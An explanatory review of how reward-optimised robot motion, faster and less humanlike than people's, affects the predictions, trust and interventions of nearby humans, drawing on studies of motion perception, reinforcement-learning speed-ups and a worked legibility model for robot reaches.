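# Robots that move unlike people: how optimised motion affects the predictions, trust and interventions of those nearby

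## How do people read the movements of others, and what changes when the other is a robot?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots share tasks and space. Part of the field examines what people infer from a robot's movements, such as an arm reaching for a cup or a delivery robot crossing a corridor, and what they then do. Engineers used to script these movements, but increasingly they train robots to produce them, and the resulting motion depends on what the training favours.

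A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. A reward is the score the policy is trained to maximise, such as points for putting a cup on a shelf, less a small penalty for every second spent. Engineers can write the reward by hand or estimate it from human demonstrations, ratings or corrections, in which case it is called a learned reward. Imitation learning instead trains the policy to copy recorded human demonstrations, without a score. Copied movements tend to include human habits, whereas training on a reward preserves those habits only where they raise the score. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats the encounter between person and robot as a game whose two players may not know each other's rewards. The robot has to estimate what the person wants, and the person has to work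 out what the robot's actions are for.

A man is chopping onions at a kitchen counter while a robot arm beside it fetches a glass from behind his cutting board. The arm was trained to favour speed, so it passes a few centimetres from his wrist, much faster than a person would reach. He may mispredict its motion, thinking it is heading for the knife, and pull his hand back into its path. He may trust it too much, letting it take a thin wine glass after a week of fetching glasses without a mishap, though it has only ever handled tumblers. He may also intervene wrongly, either by pressing the stop button on a reach that would have succeeded (an unnecessary correction) or by watching the gripper close on the rim and doing nothing, though he had time (a missed correction). Each of these errors can occur without the others. He can foresee the arm's path exactly and still misjudge its grip, or trust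 it about the right amount and still press stop because its speed startled him.

### Who is watching, and what trust means

Co-present people, meaning anyone physically near the robot, differ in what they know. The user gave the command and knows the goal. A supervisor watches the robot, ready to stop or correct it. A bystander may know neither the task nor the robot. The user needs the motion to be predictable, which means that it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legibility matters to the bystander, because it is how quickly and surely an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that legibility can fail while the robot does its job correctly. For example, an assistive arm holding a cup may not reveal whether it will hand the cup over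 or set it down.

Pagliarani and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the robot when something is at stake, while trustworthiness is how far the robot's body, behaviour and signals support the right amount of reliance in a given setting. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving a hand where it is or turning their back, and it may not match their opinion of the robot. In one experiment they cite, people carried out irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the problem. Over-trust is more trust than the robot's reliability warrants, and trust calibration is how well the two match in a given situation.

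### Reading goals and reading bodies

People expect others to reach their goals by the most efficient means the surroundings allow. Psychologists call this the teleological stance, and it appears in infancy. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes nine-month-olds who treat an animated ball as heading for another ball if it jumps over a barrier that is actually in its way. Infants of six to eight months looked longer at an inefficient reach than at an anatomically impossible one, which suggests that the inefficiency surprised them more.

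Adults expect others to move efficiently, and this expectation alters what they report seeing. In *Perceptual teleology*, Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018) showed 85 people films of a hand that reached towards an object, either straight or in an arch, and vanished midway. The viewers then touched the screen where they had last seen the fingertip. The researchers digitally added or removed an obstacle so that the same movement was efficient in one clip and inefficient in another. Viewers placed the fingertip about 9 pixels lower when the hand arched over nothing than when it arched over an obstacle, and about 6 pixels higher when it headed straight at an obstacle than when the way was clear. A static shape in place of the hand produced no such shift. In *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, McDonough and Bach (2023) repeated the experiment online with a preregistered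 plan and 133 people in the analysis, and found smaller shifts in the same directions, roughly 5 and 2.5 pixels.

The shifts are small, and because the hand was human, applying the result to robots is an inference. If that inference holds, an onlooker who expects a robot to reach directly will see its detour as smaller than it is.

On this account, people expect efficient movement, but an efficient robot can still be hard to read because its criteria for efficiency may differ from theirs. The man at the counter judges how direct a route is by the objects he can see and the effort a human arm would need. The robot's reward may include motor load, joint limits or a tenth of a second saved, so the route that scores best can look to him like a detour.

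A rival explanation, the theory of motor resonance, is that watching a movement activates the observer's own plan for making it, and the observer infers the goal from that plan. In the usual test, a person swings an arm up and down while watching someone else swing an arm sideways. The person's own arm begins to wander, an effect called interference. Kupferberg, Huber and colleagues (2012), in *Moving Just Like You*, found interference with videos of a human and, in an earlier experiment, with a humanoid robot, but not with an industrial arm on a workbench. When they turned the industrial arm's footage by 90 degrees, so that its joints lay like a human shoulder and elbow, the interference appeared. Both robots moved with a smooth, humanlike speed profile, so the arrangement of the joints is the likely cause, though only ten people saw the turned version. Speed matters too. *Atypical interference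 effect of action observation in autism spectrum conditions* summarises earlier work in which natural speed profiles caused more interference than constant speed, and notes one counter-example.

Motor resonance cannot fully explain how people read movement. *Goal representation in the infant brain* notes that infants also grasp the goals of non-human agents whose movements no human body could make. And when a person's arm drifts as they watch someone else move, the drift measures how much watching disturbs their own movement, not how well they understand what they see. The evidence fits the view that people can infer a goal from movement that doesn't match what their own bodies do, but less easily.

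In *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013) compared handovers from a person, a humanoid robot and a bare industrial arm. The giver passed six wooden cubes across a table, one at a time, and the researchers measured the delay between the giver lifting a cube and the receiver starting to reach. Each robot used either a minimum-jerk profile, which imitates the human rise and fall in speed, or a trapezoidal profile, in which the joints speed up at a constant rate, hold a steady speed, then brake. Trapezoidal profiles are common in industry because they save time.

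| Giver | Movement | Mean delay before the receiver moved |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Natural handover position | 0.23 s |
| Person | 20 cm to one side | 0.53 s |
| Humanoid robot | Minimum-jerk | 0.47 s |
| Humanoid robot | Trapezoidal | 0.61 s |
| Industrial arm | Minimum-jerk | 0.71 s |
| Industrial arm | Trapezoidal | 0.85 s |

The trapezoidal profile slowed receivers by about 0.14 seconds with either robot, although both profiles had the same duration and end points. The change of body slowed them more, by about 0.24 seconds. Receivers got faster over the six trials when a person kept to one handover position, but not with the robots. Six trials are few, and each condition had only 10 to 17 students. The two profiles may have differed in path as well as speed, because one controlled the hand's position in space and the other controlled the joint angles.

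Huber and colleagues explain the delays with a simple mathematical model of what an observer infers. The receiver combines a prior expectation of where handovers happen with a running estimate of where the giver's hand is going, and starts to reach once the uncertainty falls below a threshold. Unfamiliar motion slows the estimate. To reproduce the industrial arm's results, they also had to make the threshold stricter, as though people wanted more evidence before reaching towards that robot. They leave open why people would. Both robots followed scripted trajectories, so the experiment shows how an unfamiliar body and motion profile delay the receiver, but it does not directly test motion shaped by a reward.

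### The regularities people are used to

Human motion norms are the speeds, paths, pauses and passing habits that people expect of one another. For reaching, researchers can write some of them as equations. A hand that moves between two points travels in a nearly straight line, speeds up smoothly and slows down smoothly, so that its speed plotted against time looks like a bell. The minimum-jerk model, which Neville Hogan and Tamar Flash developed in the 1980s, reproduces this by minimising jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, over the whole movement. The resulting position is

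$$x(t) = x_0 + (x_f - x_0)(10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5)$$

where $x_0$ and $x_f$ are the start and end points and $\tau$ is the fraction of the movement time that has passed. Speed peaks at the halfway point, at 1.875 times the average. Patwardhan, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control*, checked how far the pattern extends. Thirteen people, three of them with an upper-limb difference, moved a cursor by reaching or by flexing forearm muscles, with and without sight of the cursor. Hiding the cursor made them less accurate, but the bell shape stayed.

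On curved paths the hand slows where the bend is tight. The standard description is a power law,

$$v = K r^{1/3}$$

in which $v$ is speed, $r$ the radius of the bend and $K$ a constant for overall tempo. A bend eight times tighter halves the speed. The law breaks down on straight stretches, where it predicts infinite speed, and it cannot describe starting or stopping. Todorov and Jordan (1998), in *Smoothness Maximization Along a Predefined Path Accurately Predicts the Speed Profiles*, replaced it with the assumption that the hand follows its path with as little jerk as possible. That one assumption covers both the bell shape and the slowing in curves, and it fitted their measurements better than every existing version of the power law.

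People also struggle to follow a robot that breaks this pattern. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction*, Edraki, Serré and colleagues (2026) asked 59 students to hold the handle of a robot that traced an ellipse, 30 by 10 centimetres, and to follow it without pushing or dragging. One version obeyed the power law, which on that ellipse means moving three times as fast along the flat sides as round the tips. Another kept a constant speed, and a third exaggerated the human pattern to a ratio of nine to one. People exerted more unwanted force in the constant and exaggerated versions, and average speed cannot explain the difference because every lap took three seconds. Over three days of practice, the forces in those two versions fell only for people who saw live feedback on how hard they were pushing. The exaggerated version matters for design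 because exaggerating a human trait did not make the robot easier to follow. This robot too followed a preprogrammed motion, and many participants wore blindfolds, so the experiment concerns motion that people feel more than motion they see.

Walking has looser rules. Pedestrians with a destination usually take the shortest route at their own comfortable speed and keep some distance from other people and from walls, according to *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds*. When two meet head-on, each must pick a side. In the controlled trials in *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009), walkers preferred one side, and the preference grew stronger as they reacted to each other. Local habit probably plays a part; *Go left or right?* (2019) cites observations and a survey in Korea in which more pedestrians preferred the right.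 *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of robot navigation, counts who goes first at a crossing among the less well-defined conventions and cites a user study whose participants preferred a robot that stopped to let them pass.

A robot that ignores these habits leaves the person to do more of the work of avoiding a collision. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, the robot kept to a straight line and people stepped aside when it came very close, whereas two people would normally both adjust. People were also less comfortable when the robot overtook them than when it passed them. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* describes two experiments by Vassallo and co-workers on crossing paths. People gave way to a mobile robot even when they were in a position to pass first, which they did not do with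 other people. After the researchers programmed the robot to avoid collisions as a person would, people behaved towards it much as they do towards each other.

### What "unlike human motion" covers

A robot's motion can differ from a person's in several respects at once, including speed, path and timing, but experiments rarely vary more than one or two. Pagliarani and colleagues note that close, rapid approaches can trigger an involuntary startle, which knowing the robot's goal may not prevent. The path can be unusual even at an ordinary speed, as when an arm swings its elbow wide or brings a cup in from behind. Timing is how speed and pauses are distributed over the movement, which is roughly what the handover experiment varied while holding duration and end points fixed.

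People look at an object before they reach for it, and a partner can use that glance to anticipate the reach, but a robot arm without a head gives no such cue. Adding a head helps under certain conditions. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 49 people sorted cubes opposite a humanoid that looked towards one of two bins. When its gaze was right 80% of the time, people made fewer errors after correct hints than after wrong ones, but only on hard trials. When it was right half the time, there was no such difference. In the six experiments of *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* (Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, 2022), people were slower to work out what a robot was looking at or about to do than they were with a human.

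Finally, robots can differ from people in reaction time, which here means how soon the robot responds when a person moves. A robot whose controller replans many times a second can swerve before anyone expects a response, while one with a slow controller can stand still for so long that, as Pagliarani and colleagues observe, the pause might mean caution, yielding, replanning or failure.

### Efficient, humanlike, readable

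"Efficient", "humanlike" and "readable" describe separate qualities of motion. Efficient motion does well on whatever measure the designer chose to optimise. Humanlike motion follows the norms of human movement. Readable motion lets a particular observer form correct expectations.

An arm that follows the humanlike minimum-jerk curve takes longer than one that moves at top speed throughout. Suppose an arm has to travel half a metre and may not exceed one metre per second. At constant top speed, it needs half a second, ignoring starting and stopping. On the minimum-jerk curve, it reaches top speed only for an instant, so the same trip takes 0.94 seconds. A reward that penalises time and does not include smoothness therefore favours the less humanlike movement.

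Training a robot to imitate people can make its movements look more human. Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, trained a simulated arm on 3,142 handwritten letters, and 21 viewers gave its writing an average of 71.5 on a scale from robotic (0) to human (100). The score reflects the finished letters as well as the arm's strokes, and the viewers did not have to predict what the arm would do next.

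Readability depends on the observer in a way that the other two do not. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard case, in which a robot reaches for one of two targets that stand side by side. A straight reach is efficient, and it is also how a person would normally reach. Suppose the targets are glasses and a man has asked for the left one. He finds the straight reach entirely predictable, but a visitor who did not hear the request cannot tell which glass the arm is going for until it has almost arrived. If the arm curved to the left early, she could tell sooner, but the path would be longer.

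## Why does optimising a reward make a robot faster and less humanlike?

A path that makes it clearer that the robot is reaching for the glass takes longer, and most rewards in robot learning penalise delay. They can do so even when the engineers reward only finishing the task.

### How a reward puts a price on time

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot attempts the task and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Most such algorithms also shrink later rewards, multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for each unit of time before they arrive. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, a success after $T$ seconds is worth $\gamma^T$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, that is 0.90 after ten seconds and 0.55 after a minute.

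Engineers include the discount partly for mathematical convenience, because it keeps long sums of rewards finite, but it also makes a success worth less the later it comes. How much less depends on how often the discount applies. Some robot arms receive 50 commands a second, and a discount of 0.99 per command leaves a success worth only 0.61 of its full value after one second.

Other rewards penalise time openly. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a two-armed robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Each step before the end of an attempt costs one point, and a failure costs a further large amount $C$. There is no discount. If attempts last $T$ steps on average and succeed with probability $p$, the expected score is roughly

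$$J = -T - (1-p)\,C$$

A change that saves ten steps raises the score if it adds less than $10/C$ to the probability of failure. Engineers decide how much extra risk to accept for each step saved when they choose $C$.

Deadlines also favour faster motion, because a slow robot can fail without making a mistake. Amin and colleagues count a double espresso as a failure if it takes more than 200 seconds, and most of the failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time.

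### A worked example with stacked cups

*RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides figures that show how a discount can favour a faster policy that fails slightly more often. The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations of a person remotely steering a robot arm (teleoperation) to stack cups. RePace divides each recording into short windows. A language model then assigns each window its original speed, 1.5 times that speed or twice that speed, based on the scene, the recorded motion and how much detail the faster version would lose. A policy learns to imitate the shortened recordings. The comparison below also includes a policy trained on recordings that the researchers accelerated by a factor of 1.5 throughout.

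| Training data | Successes in 32 trials | Mean time of a success | Success rate × $0.99^{\text{time}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 23 (71.9%) | 41.6 s | 0.47 |
| RePace | 22 (68.8%) | 21.4 s | 0.55 |
| Uniform acceleration | 20 (62.5%) | 26.8 s | 0.48 |

The last column is an illustration and is not part of RePace, which speeds up demonstrations and is not itself reinforcement learning. The column also applies the discount to the mean time, whereas a real training run would apply it to each attempt.

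The RePace policy scores higher than the original although it failed one more time, and it would still score higher with another three failures. Uniform acceleration also scores slightly higher than the original, despite three more failures. This ranking depends on the discount. Above about 0.998 per second, time matters so little that the original policy beats RePace. An engineer who sets the discount to make training stable may therefore also be deciding, perhaps unintentionally, how many dropped cups are acceptable for a faster robot.

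### What imitation copies

Without a reward, nothing pushes a policy to move faster than its demonstrations, which are often slow. Lee and colleagues note that even experienced operators may steer a robot cautiously to avoid mistakes, and that a policy can copy this slow pace even in open space. The equipment also slows operators down. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an operator using ALOHA, a widely used two-armed teleoperation system, needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and stick it on a box, and over 22 to fit a velcro shoe onto a foot. A person using their own hands needs less than five seconds for either task. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that novice operators often hesitate where experienced ones do not, so the same motion appears in the data at very different speeds.

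A robot trained by imitation therefore follows a path that a person chose, but more slowly than that person would move unaided. Speeding it up may at first bring it closer to human pace. Claims that a trained robot is faster than a human usually compare it with a teleoperator, so the robot may still be slower than a person doing the task by hand.

### What training on a reward did to speed

Yuan and colleagues left an imitation policy unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a second policy that sets its speed. From camera images and joint positions, the second policy chooses a multiplier $v$ for the next stretch of movement. Its reward is

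$$r = \alpha v^{\beta} + r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ sets the weight of speed against success, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the bonus rises with speed. Across six tasks, three simulated and three real, the robot worked more than 2.4 times as fast as the original policy. It poured almonds into a container in 200 steps instead of 500, hurrying while it opened the lid and picked up the can, then slowing down to pour. With $\beta = 0$, which removes any preference for higher multipliers and leaves the discount as the only pressure on time, training was unstable. Too high a $\beta$ produced a policy that sacrificed success for speed. The second policy changes the timing of the planned movements, so the arm largely keeps to the kind of path that its demonstrators used.

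In *SpeedAug* (2025), Nam, Cho and colleagues let the movements change as well. They first trained an imitation policy on demonstrations accelerated by random factors, so that it could move at a range of tempos. They then refined it through reinforcement learning, with a time-discounted reward of 1 for completing the task. After 16 minutes of online practice, a real arm putting blocks into a box went from 11.4 successful placements a minute to 20.76, with no more interventions per success than before. It learned to lift and carry quickly but to approach each block slowly. In simulation, the method made policies two to three times faster, with success rates above 99%.

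These two methods were designed to make robots faster. Amin and colleagues used a general method for improving robots, and their policy also became faster. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain before success, and actions that do well enough against this prediction receive a positive label. After training, the engineers prompt the policy to produce positively labelled actions. Practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour in espresso making and in folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate.

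Amin and colleagues' experiment with T-shirts and shorts shows why speed keeps rising after a task has become reliable. Two rounds of practice, without human corrections, increased throughput by 50%. The first round took the success rate above 90%, while the second mainly increased throughput. With few failures left to remove, the policy could improve mainly by getting faster. In other tasks, where people did correct the robot, the researchers found the corrections useful for large mistakes but unlikely to improve overall speed.

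Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, focused on the hardest few seconds of a task, such as pushing an Ethernet plug into its socket. A supervisor marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the only incentive for speed was a discount, which made later successes worth less. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes the same work. At 50 steps a second, the median insertion took the trained policy 66 steps (about 1.3 seconds), teleoperators 146 steps (2.9 seconds) and the original model 228 steps (4.6 seconds). Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than every demonstration.

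In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report a smaller lead over people. Their robot pushed a T-shaped block into position 20 times, while in the same period the expert who had supplied the demonstrations managed 17 and a beginner 13. Both people operated the robot remotely, so neither comparison shows whether the robot is faster than a person using their own hands.

### What the reward leaves out

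Success and time determine most of the score in these experiments, and no reward includes a term for how well an onlooker would understand the motion. Suppose a reach that is easy for an onlooker to read takes a tenth of a second longer than a direct one. At a discount of 0.99 per second, the readable reach loses 0.1% of its value, and nothing in the reward offsets the loss. An optimiser that can detect the difference will select the direct reach.

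A loss that small may be undetectable amid the random variation in a few hundred attempts on a real robot. Motion can also stay readable when the fastest path happens to be the clear one, but the reward does nothing to ensure this.

Some rewards penalise human habits directly. In the block-pushing task, Lei and colleagues subtract a point for every step in which the block hardly moves, which is about as much as the largest possible penalty for having it in the wrong place. A person might stop pushing for a moment to let someone reach across the table, but for the robot that pause would be among the most heavily penalised things it could do.

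Optimisation can change a robot's path as well as its speed. In their simulations, Nam and colleagues also trained policies that began from demonstrations accelerated by one constant factor. Some of these policies started too fast for the task and learned winding movements to compensate, so their paths were much longer than those of SpeedAug's policies for the same completion time. Two very different paths can earn almost the same reward, and which one the robot learns may depend on where training started. Optimisation can also shorten a path, as in *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), where reinforcement learning produced shorter trajectories than imitation.

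The Ethernet robot learned a movement that was not in its demonstrations. The original model often approached the socket, backed off slightly, adjusted and tried again. The trained policy usually inserted the plug in one fluid motion, and if the first push failed, it kept pushing and wiggled the plug until it slid in. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that the method can go beyond imitating human strategies. It is good evidence that the robot found the movement through practice, but weaker evidence that the movement is unlike a person's, since people also wiggle stiff plugs. It may matter more to an observer that the robot no longer hesitates, because the observer could have taken hesitation as a sign that the plug was misaligned.

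How far a policy drifts from its demonstrations also depends on how firmly the training ties it to them. Xu and colleagues train their policy to maximise

$$Q(s,a) - \beta\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

where $Q$ is the predicted future reward of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\tilde a$ is the action that the imitation-trained model proposes, and $\beta$ here is the strength of the tie. The policy departs from the model's proposal only where the predicted gain outweighs the penalty for departing. Human habits that cost little time can therefore survive. Removing the tie made the robot perform much worse, because it then had to search the whole range of possible movements, so there are practical reasons to keep it.

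A robot trained in simulation can learn without human demonstrations because it can practise millions of times without breaking anything. It can also exploit small advantages that a few hours on a real arm would not reveal. The movements it learns suit its own joints. An arm with seven joints can usually hold a cup in one position with its elbow in many different places, and a reward that depends only on the cup is the same for all of them. If swinging the elbow out towards a bystander saves a few milliseconds, training favours that posture. Likewise, a wrist that turns through a full circle can unscrew a lid with fewer changes of grip than a human wrist needs. This part of the explanation is an inference from how the training works. The real robots described above all started from human demonstrations, so they are a poor test of it.

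### Would a penalty on jerky motion fix this?

Optimised motion doesn't have to look strange. Engineers often penalise abrupt changes in a robot's commands, and human reaching is also close to the smoothest movement possible, as the minimum-jerk model describes. In most of their tasks, Lei and colleagues combine a small time penalty with a penalty on jittery actions. A robot trained this way may well move more like a person than one trained on time alone, although they did not measure human likeness.

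A short calculation shows how much such a penalty can achieve. For a minimum-jerk reach over a distance $D$ in time $T$, the squared jerk added up over the movement is $720D^2/T^5$. If the reward subtracts $c$ for each second and $\lambda$ for each unit of squared jerk, the total cost of the reach is

$$cT + \lambda\,\frac{720D^2}{T^5}$$

and the duration with the lowest cost is

$$T^* = \left(\frac{3600\,\lambda D^2}{c}\right)^{1/6}$$

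If the motors can keep up, the best movement has the human bell-shaped speed profile whatever the two weights are. Their ratio sets the duration, which halves if the time penalty is made 64 times heavier. Unless the engineer has chosen the weights to match human timing, the robot reaches smoothly but at a pace that no one beside it expects.

Moon and colleagues show that a robot can move both quickly and smoothly. They retimed demonstrations to a tempo taken from faster human demonstrators and added a controller that minimises jerk. On 120 simulated tasks, at 2.4 times the original speed, their policy moved with 52% less jerk than a uniformly accelerated one and succeeded more often. A real arm stacked cups in 3.50 seconds instead of 6.02 and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Because their policy learned by imitation, the result leaves open whether optimising a reward would also produce fast,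 smooth motion.

A penalty on the energy used by the robot's motors would also discourage wasteful movement. But the posture that uses the least energy may be awkward for a human arm, in which case the penalty would make the motion less humanlike. Neither penalty depends on what an observer knows, so a smooth, efficient reach can still leave its goal unclear.

### The people around these robots

Several of these robots worked close to people. Lei and colleagues' robot made orange juice for customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours. In tests where people dragged, pushed and tapped the objects it was handling, it still succeeded in 96% of trials on average. Amin and colleagues' laundry robot folded clothes in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours, and their box-assembling robot made packaging for a factory. In Nam and colleagues' block experiment, a person supplied a new block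 after each successful grasp and could stop the robot if it did anything dangerous.

These studies mainly report the robots' success, speed and robustness. They do not report whether the customers, residents or operators could predict what the robot would do next, how far they trusted it, or whether they stepped in at the right moments. The person handing over blocks would have been a good participant to test, because they had to decide when to stop the robot while keeping up with a pace that nearly doubled over two rounds of training.

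## When does an efficient movement hide the robot's goal?

A direct reach for one of two glasses that stand side by side is predictable to the person who asked for it, but not legible to a visitor who did not hear the request. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave a mathematical account of the difference. They start from two inferences that people make about each other. Someone who knows a person's goal can infer the movement that will follow, and someone who sees the movement can infer the goal. Predictable motion supports the first inference and legible motion the second. Let $\xi$ be a whole path, $G$ the goal, and $\xi_{S\to Q}$ the part of the path from the start $S$ to the robot's current position $Q$. Then

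$$\text{predictable motion maximises } P(\xi \mid G), \qquad \text{legible motion maximises } P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q})$$

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual handwriting, as their friends would expect, but they write more carefully in a note that someone else has to read.

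An efficient movement hides the robot's goal when a long stretch of the best path to that goal is also nearly the best path to another. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion would be legible too. By Bayes' rule, $P(G \mid \xi)$ is proportional to $P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$, so predictable motion is legible when an efficient movement towards the true goal would be very unlikely under any other goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a corridor, where nobody could mistake the efficient path to one end for a path to the other.

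### From the cost of a path to a belief about the goal

To put numbers on this, a robot needs an observer model, meaning a mathematical model of what a person watching it will infer or expect. Dragan and colleagues built theirs on the finding that people expect others to act efficiently. A cost $C[\xi]$, such as the length of the path, measures inefficiency. The observer expects the cheapest path but does not rule out the others, and each path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises:

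$$P(\xi) \propto \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Suppose the observer has seen the robot move from $S$ to $Q$. To find how probable that opening is if the goal is $G$, Dragan and Srinivasa take all the paths from $S$ to $G$ that begin this way and divide their total probability by that of all the paths from $S$ to $G$. There are infinitely many paths, so they approximate each total by the contribution of its cheapest path, times a constant. Write $V_G(Q)$ for the cost-to-go, which is the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$. The result is

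$$P(\xi_{S\to Q} \mid G) \approx \frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}$$

The numerator reflects the cost so far plus the cheapest way to finish, and the denominator reflects the cheapest path from the start. If the robot has wasted nothing on its way to $G$, the ratio is 1. It shrinks as the waste grows. Bayes' rule turns it into a belief about the goal:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))}\,P(G)$$

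Here $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought each goal was beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities of the candidate goals add up to 1.

The cost so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. This leaves $V_G(S) - V_G(Q)$, which measures how much closer the robot has come to each goal. The observer in this model therefore judges by where the arm is now and ignores the path it took.

A legible path should raise the probability of the true goal $G^*$ early. The legibility score averages that probability over the movement's duration $T$, giving earlier moments more weight:

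$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this score. Other researchers have moved away from hand-written cost functions. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes methods that learn legible motion from data, and generative models that can vary how clearly a movement reveals its goal.

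### Two glasses and two routes

A robot hand starts at S = (0, 0) and reaches for glass B at (1, 4). Glass A stands at (−1, 4). The observer initially thinks either glass is equally likely to be the goal and expects short paths, with a penalty of 5 per unit of length. Each glass is $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$ units from the start, so the direct path to either has a penalty of $V_A(S) = V_B(S) = 5\sqrt{17} \approx 20.62$.

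The hand can go straight to B, passing through (0.25, 1), or swing out to (1, 1) and go straight ahead from there.

| | Straight path, seen at (0.25, 1) | Detour, seen at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 5.15 | 7.07 |
| Cost-to-go to B | 15.46 | 15.00 |
| Cost-to-go to A | 16.25 | 18.03 |
| Wasted cost if the goal is B | 0 | 1.46 |
| Wasted cost if the goal is A | 0.79 | 4.48 |
| Probability of the movement given B, relative to a straight reach | 1 | 0.233 |
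| Probability of the movement given A, relative to a straight reach | 0.455 | 0.011 |
| Observer's belief in B | 1 / 1.455 = 0.69 | 0.233 / 0.245 = 0.95 |

The wasted cost is the cost so far plus the cost-to-go, minus 20.62. Each relative probability is $e$ raised to minus the wasted cost.

The detour is 4.41 units long, 7% longer than the straight path. It looks odd whichever glass the hand is going for, but far odder if the glass is A. Yammanuru and colleagues point out that a robot can make its goal clearer either by doing what people would expect for that goal or by doing what they would not expect for the others. The detour does the second. The drawback is that, to a user who asked for glass B, the detour is only about a quarter as probable as the straight reach.

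Part of the gap between 0.69 and 0.95 arises because the hand has travelled further when the observer sees it at (1, 1). The straight path would give B 0.77 after the same distance, 1.41 units, and 0.95 when the hand is almost 60% of the way to the glass.

This calculation leaves out speed, but speed determines how long the observer has to act on the prediction. If a unit is 10 centimetres and the hand moves at 25 centimetres a second, an observer has about 0.7 seconds between becoming 95% sure of the goal and the hand arriving by the straight path, or 1.2 seconds by the detour. At a metre a second, those times fall to about 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, a later paper, also approximates the observer's belief from positions alone, without velocity.

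### What people made of the two kinds of path

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the theory with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. For each character, the researchers designed one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility; none of the motion came from a policy trained on a reward. They slowed the videos down, kept HERB's timing, elbow and fingers the same on both paths, and cropped out the human's head so that gaze could not reveal the goal.

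To measure predictability, the researchers told people the goal, asked them to imagine and draw the path they expected, then had them rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The more predictable path scored 0.8 points higher on average. The difference appeared for the dot and the human, but people found HERB's more legible path at least as predictable as its other one.

In a follow-up, five people without technical training described how they thought HERB would reach. Two expected it to come in from the right, one because they thought its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object, and one because they thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third thought it would move one joint at a time, a fourth that it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth that it would push against the other object for support. All five may have expected an efficient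 reach, but they disagreed about what would be efficient for HERB.

Other participants were not told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the more legible paths and 5.73 for the more predictable ones, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at random times. The type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. A large effect would have been surprising for HERB, because the computed legibility scores of its two paths were similar, at 0.67 and 0.63.

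Exaggeration helped least when a human did the reaching. People who watched the human were usually right but answered later. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a small departure makes them less confident. If so, a robot with a very humanlike arm may have less room to exaggerate than one that looks like a machine, though they did not test this.

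### When exaggeration stops helping

An optimiser that maximises the legibility score can exaggerate a movement without limit. Suppose the hand swings out to (3, 1) before turning towards glass B. This path is 64% longer than the straight one, and the formula gives B a probability of 0.999. But even if B is the goal, this path is only about two millionths as probable as a straight reach. B still scores highly because the formula considers only A and B, and A explains the path even less well.

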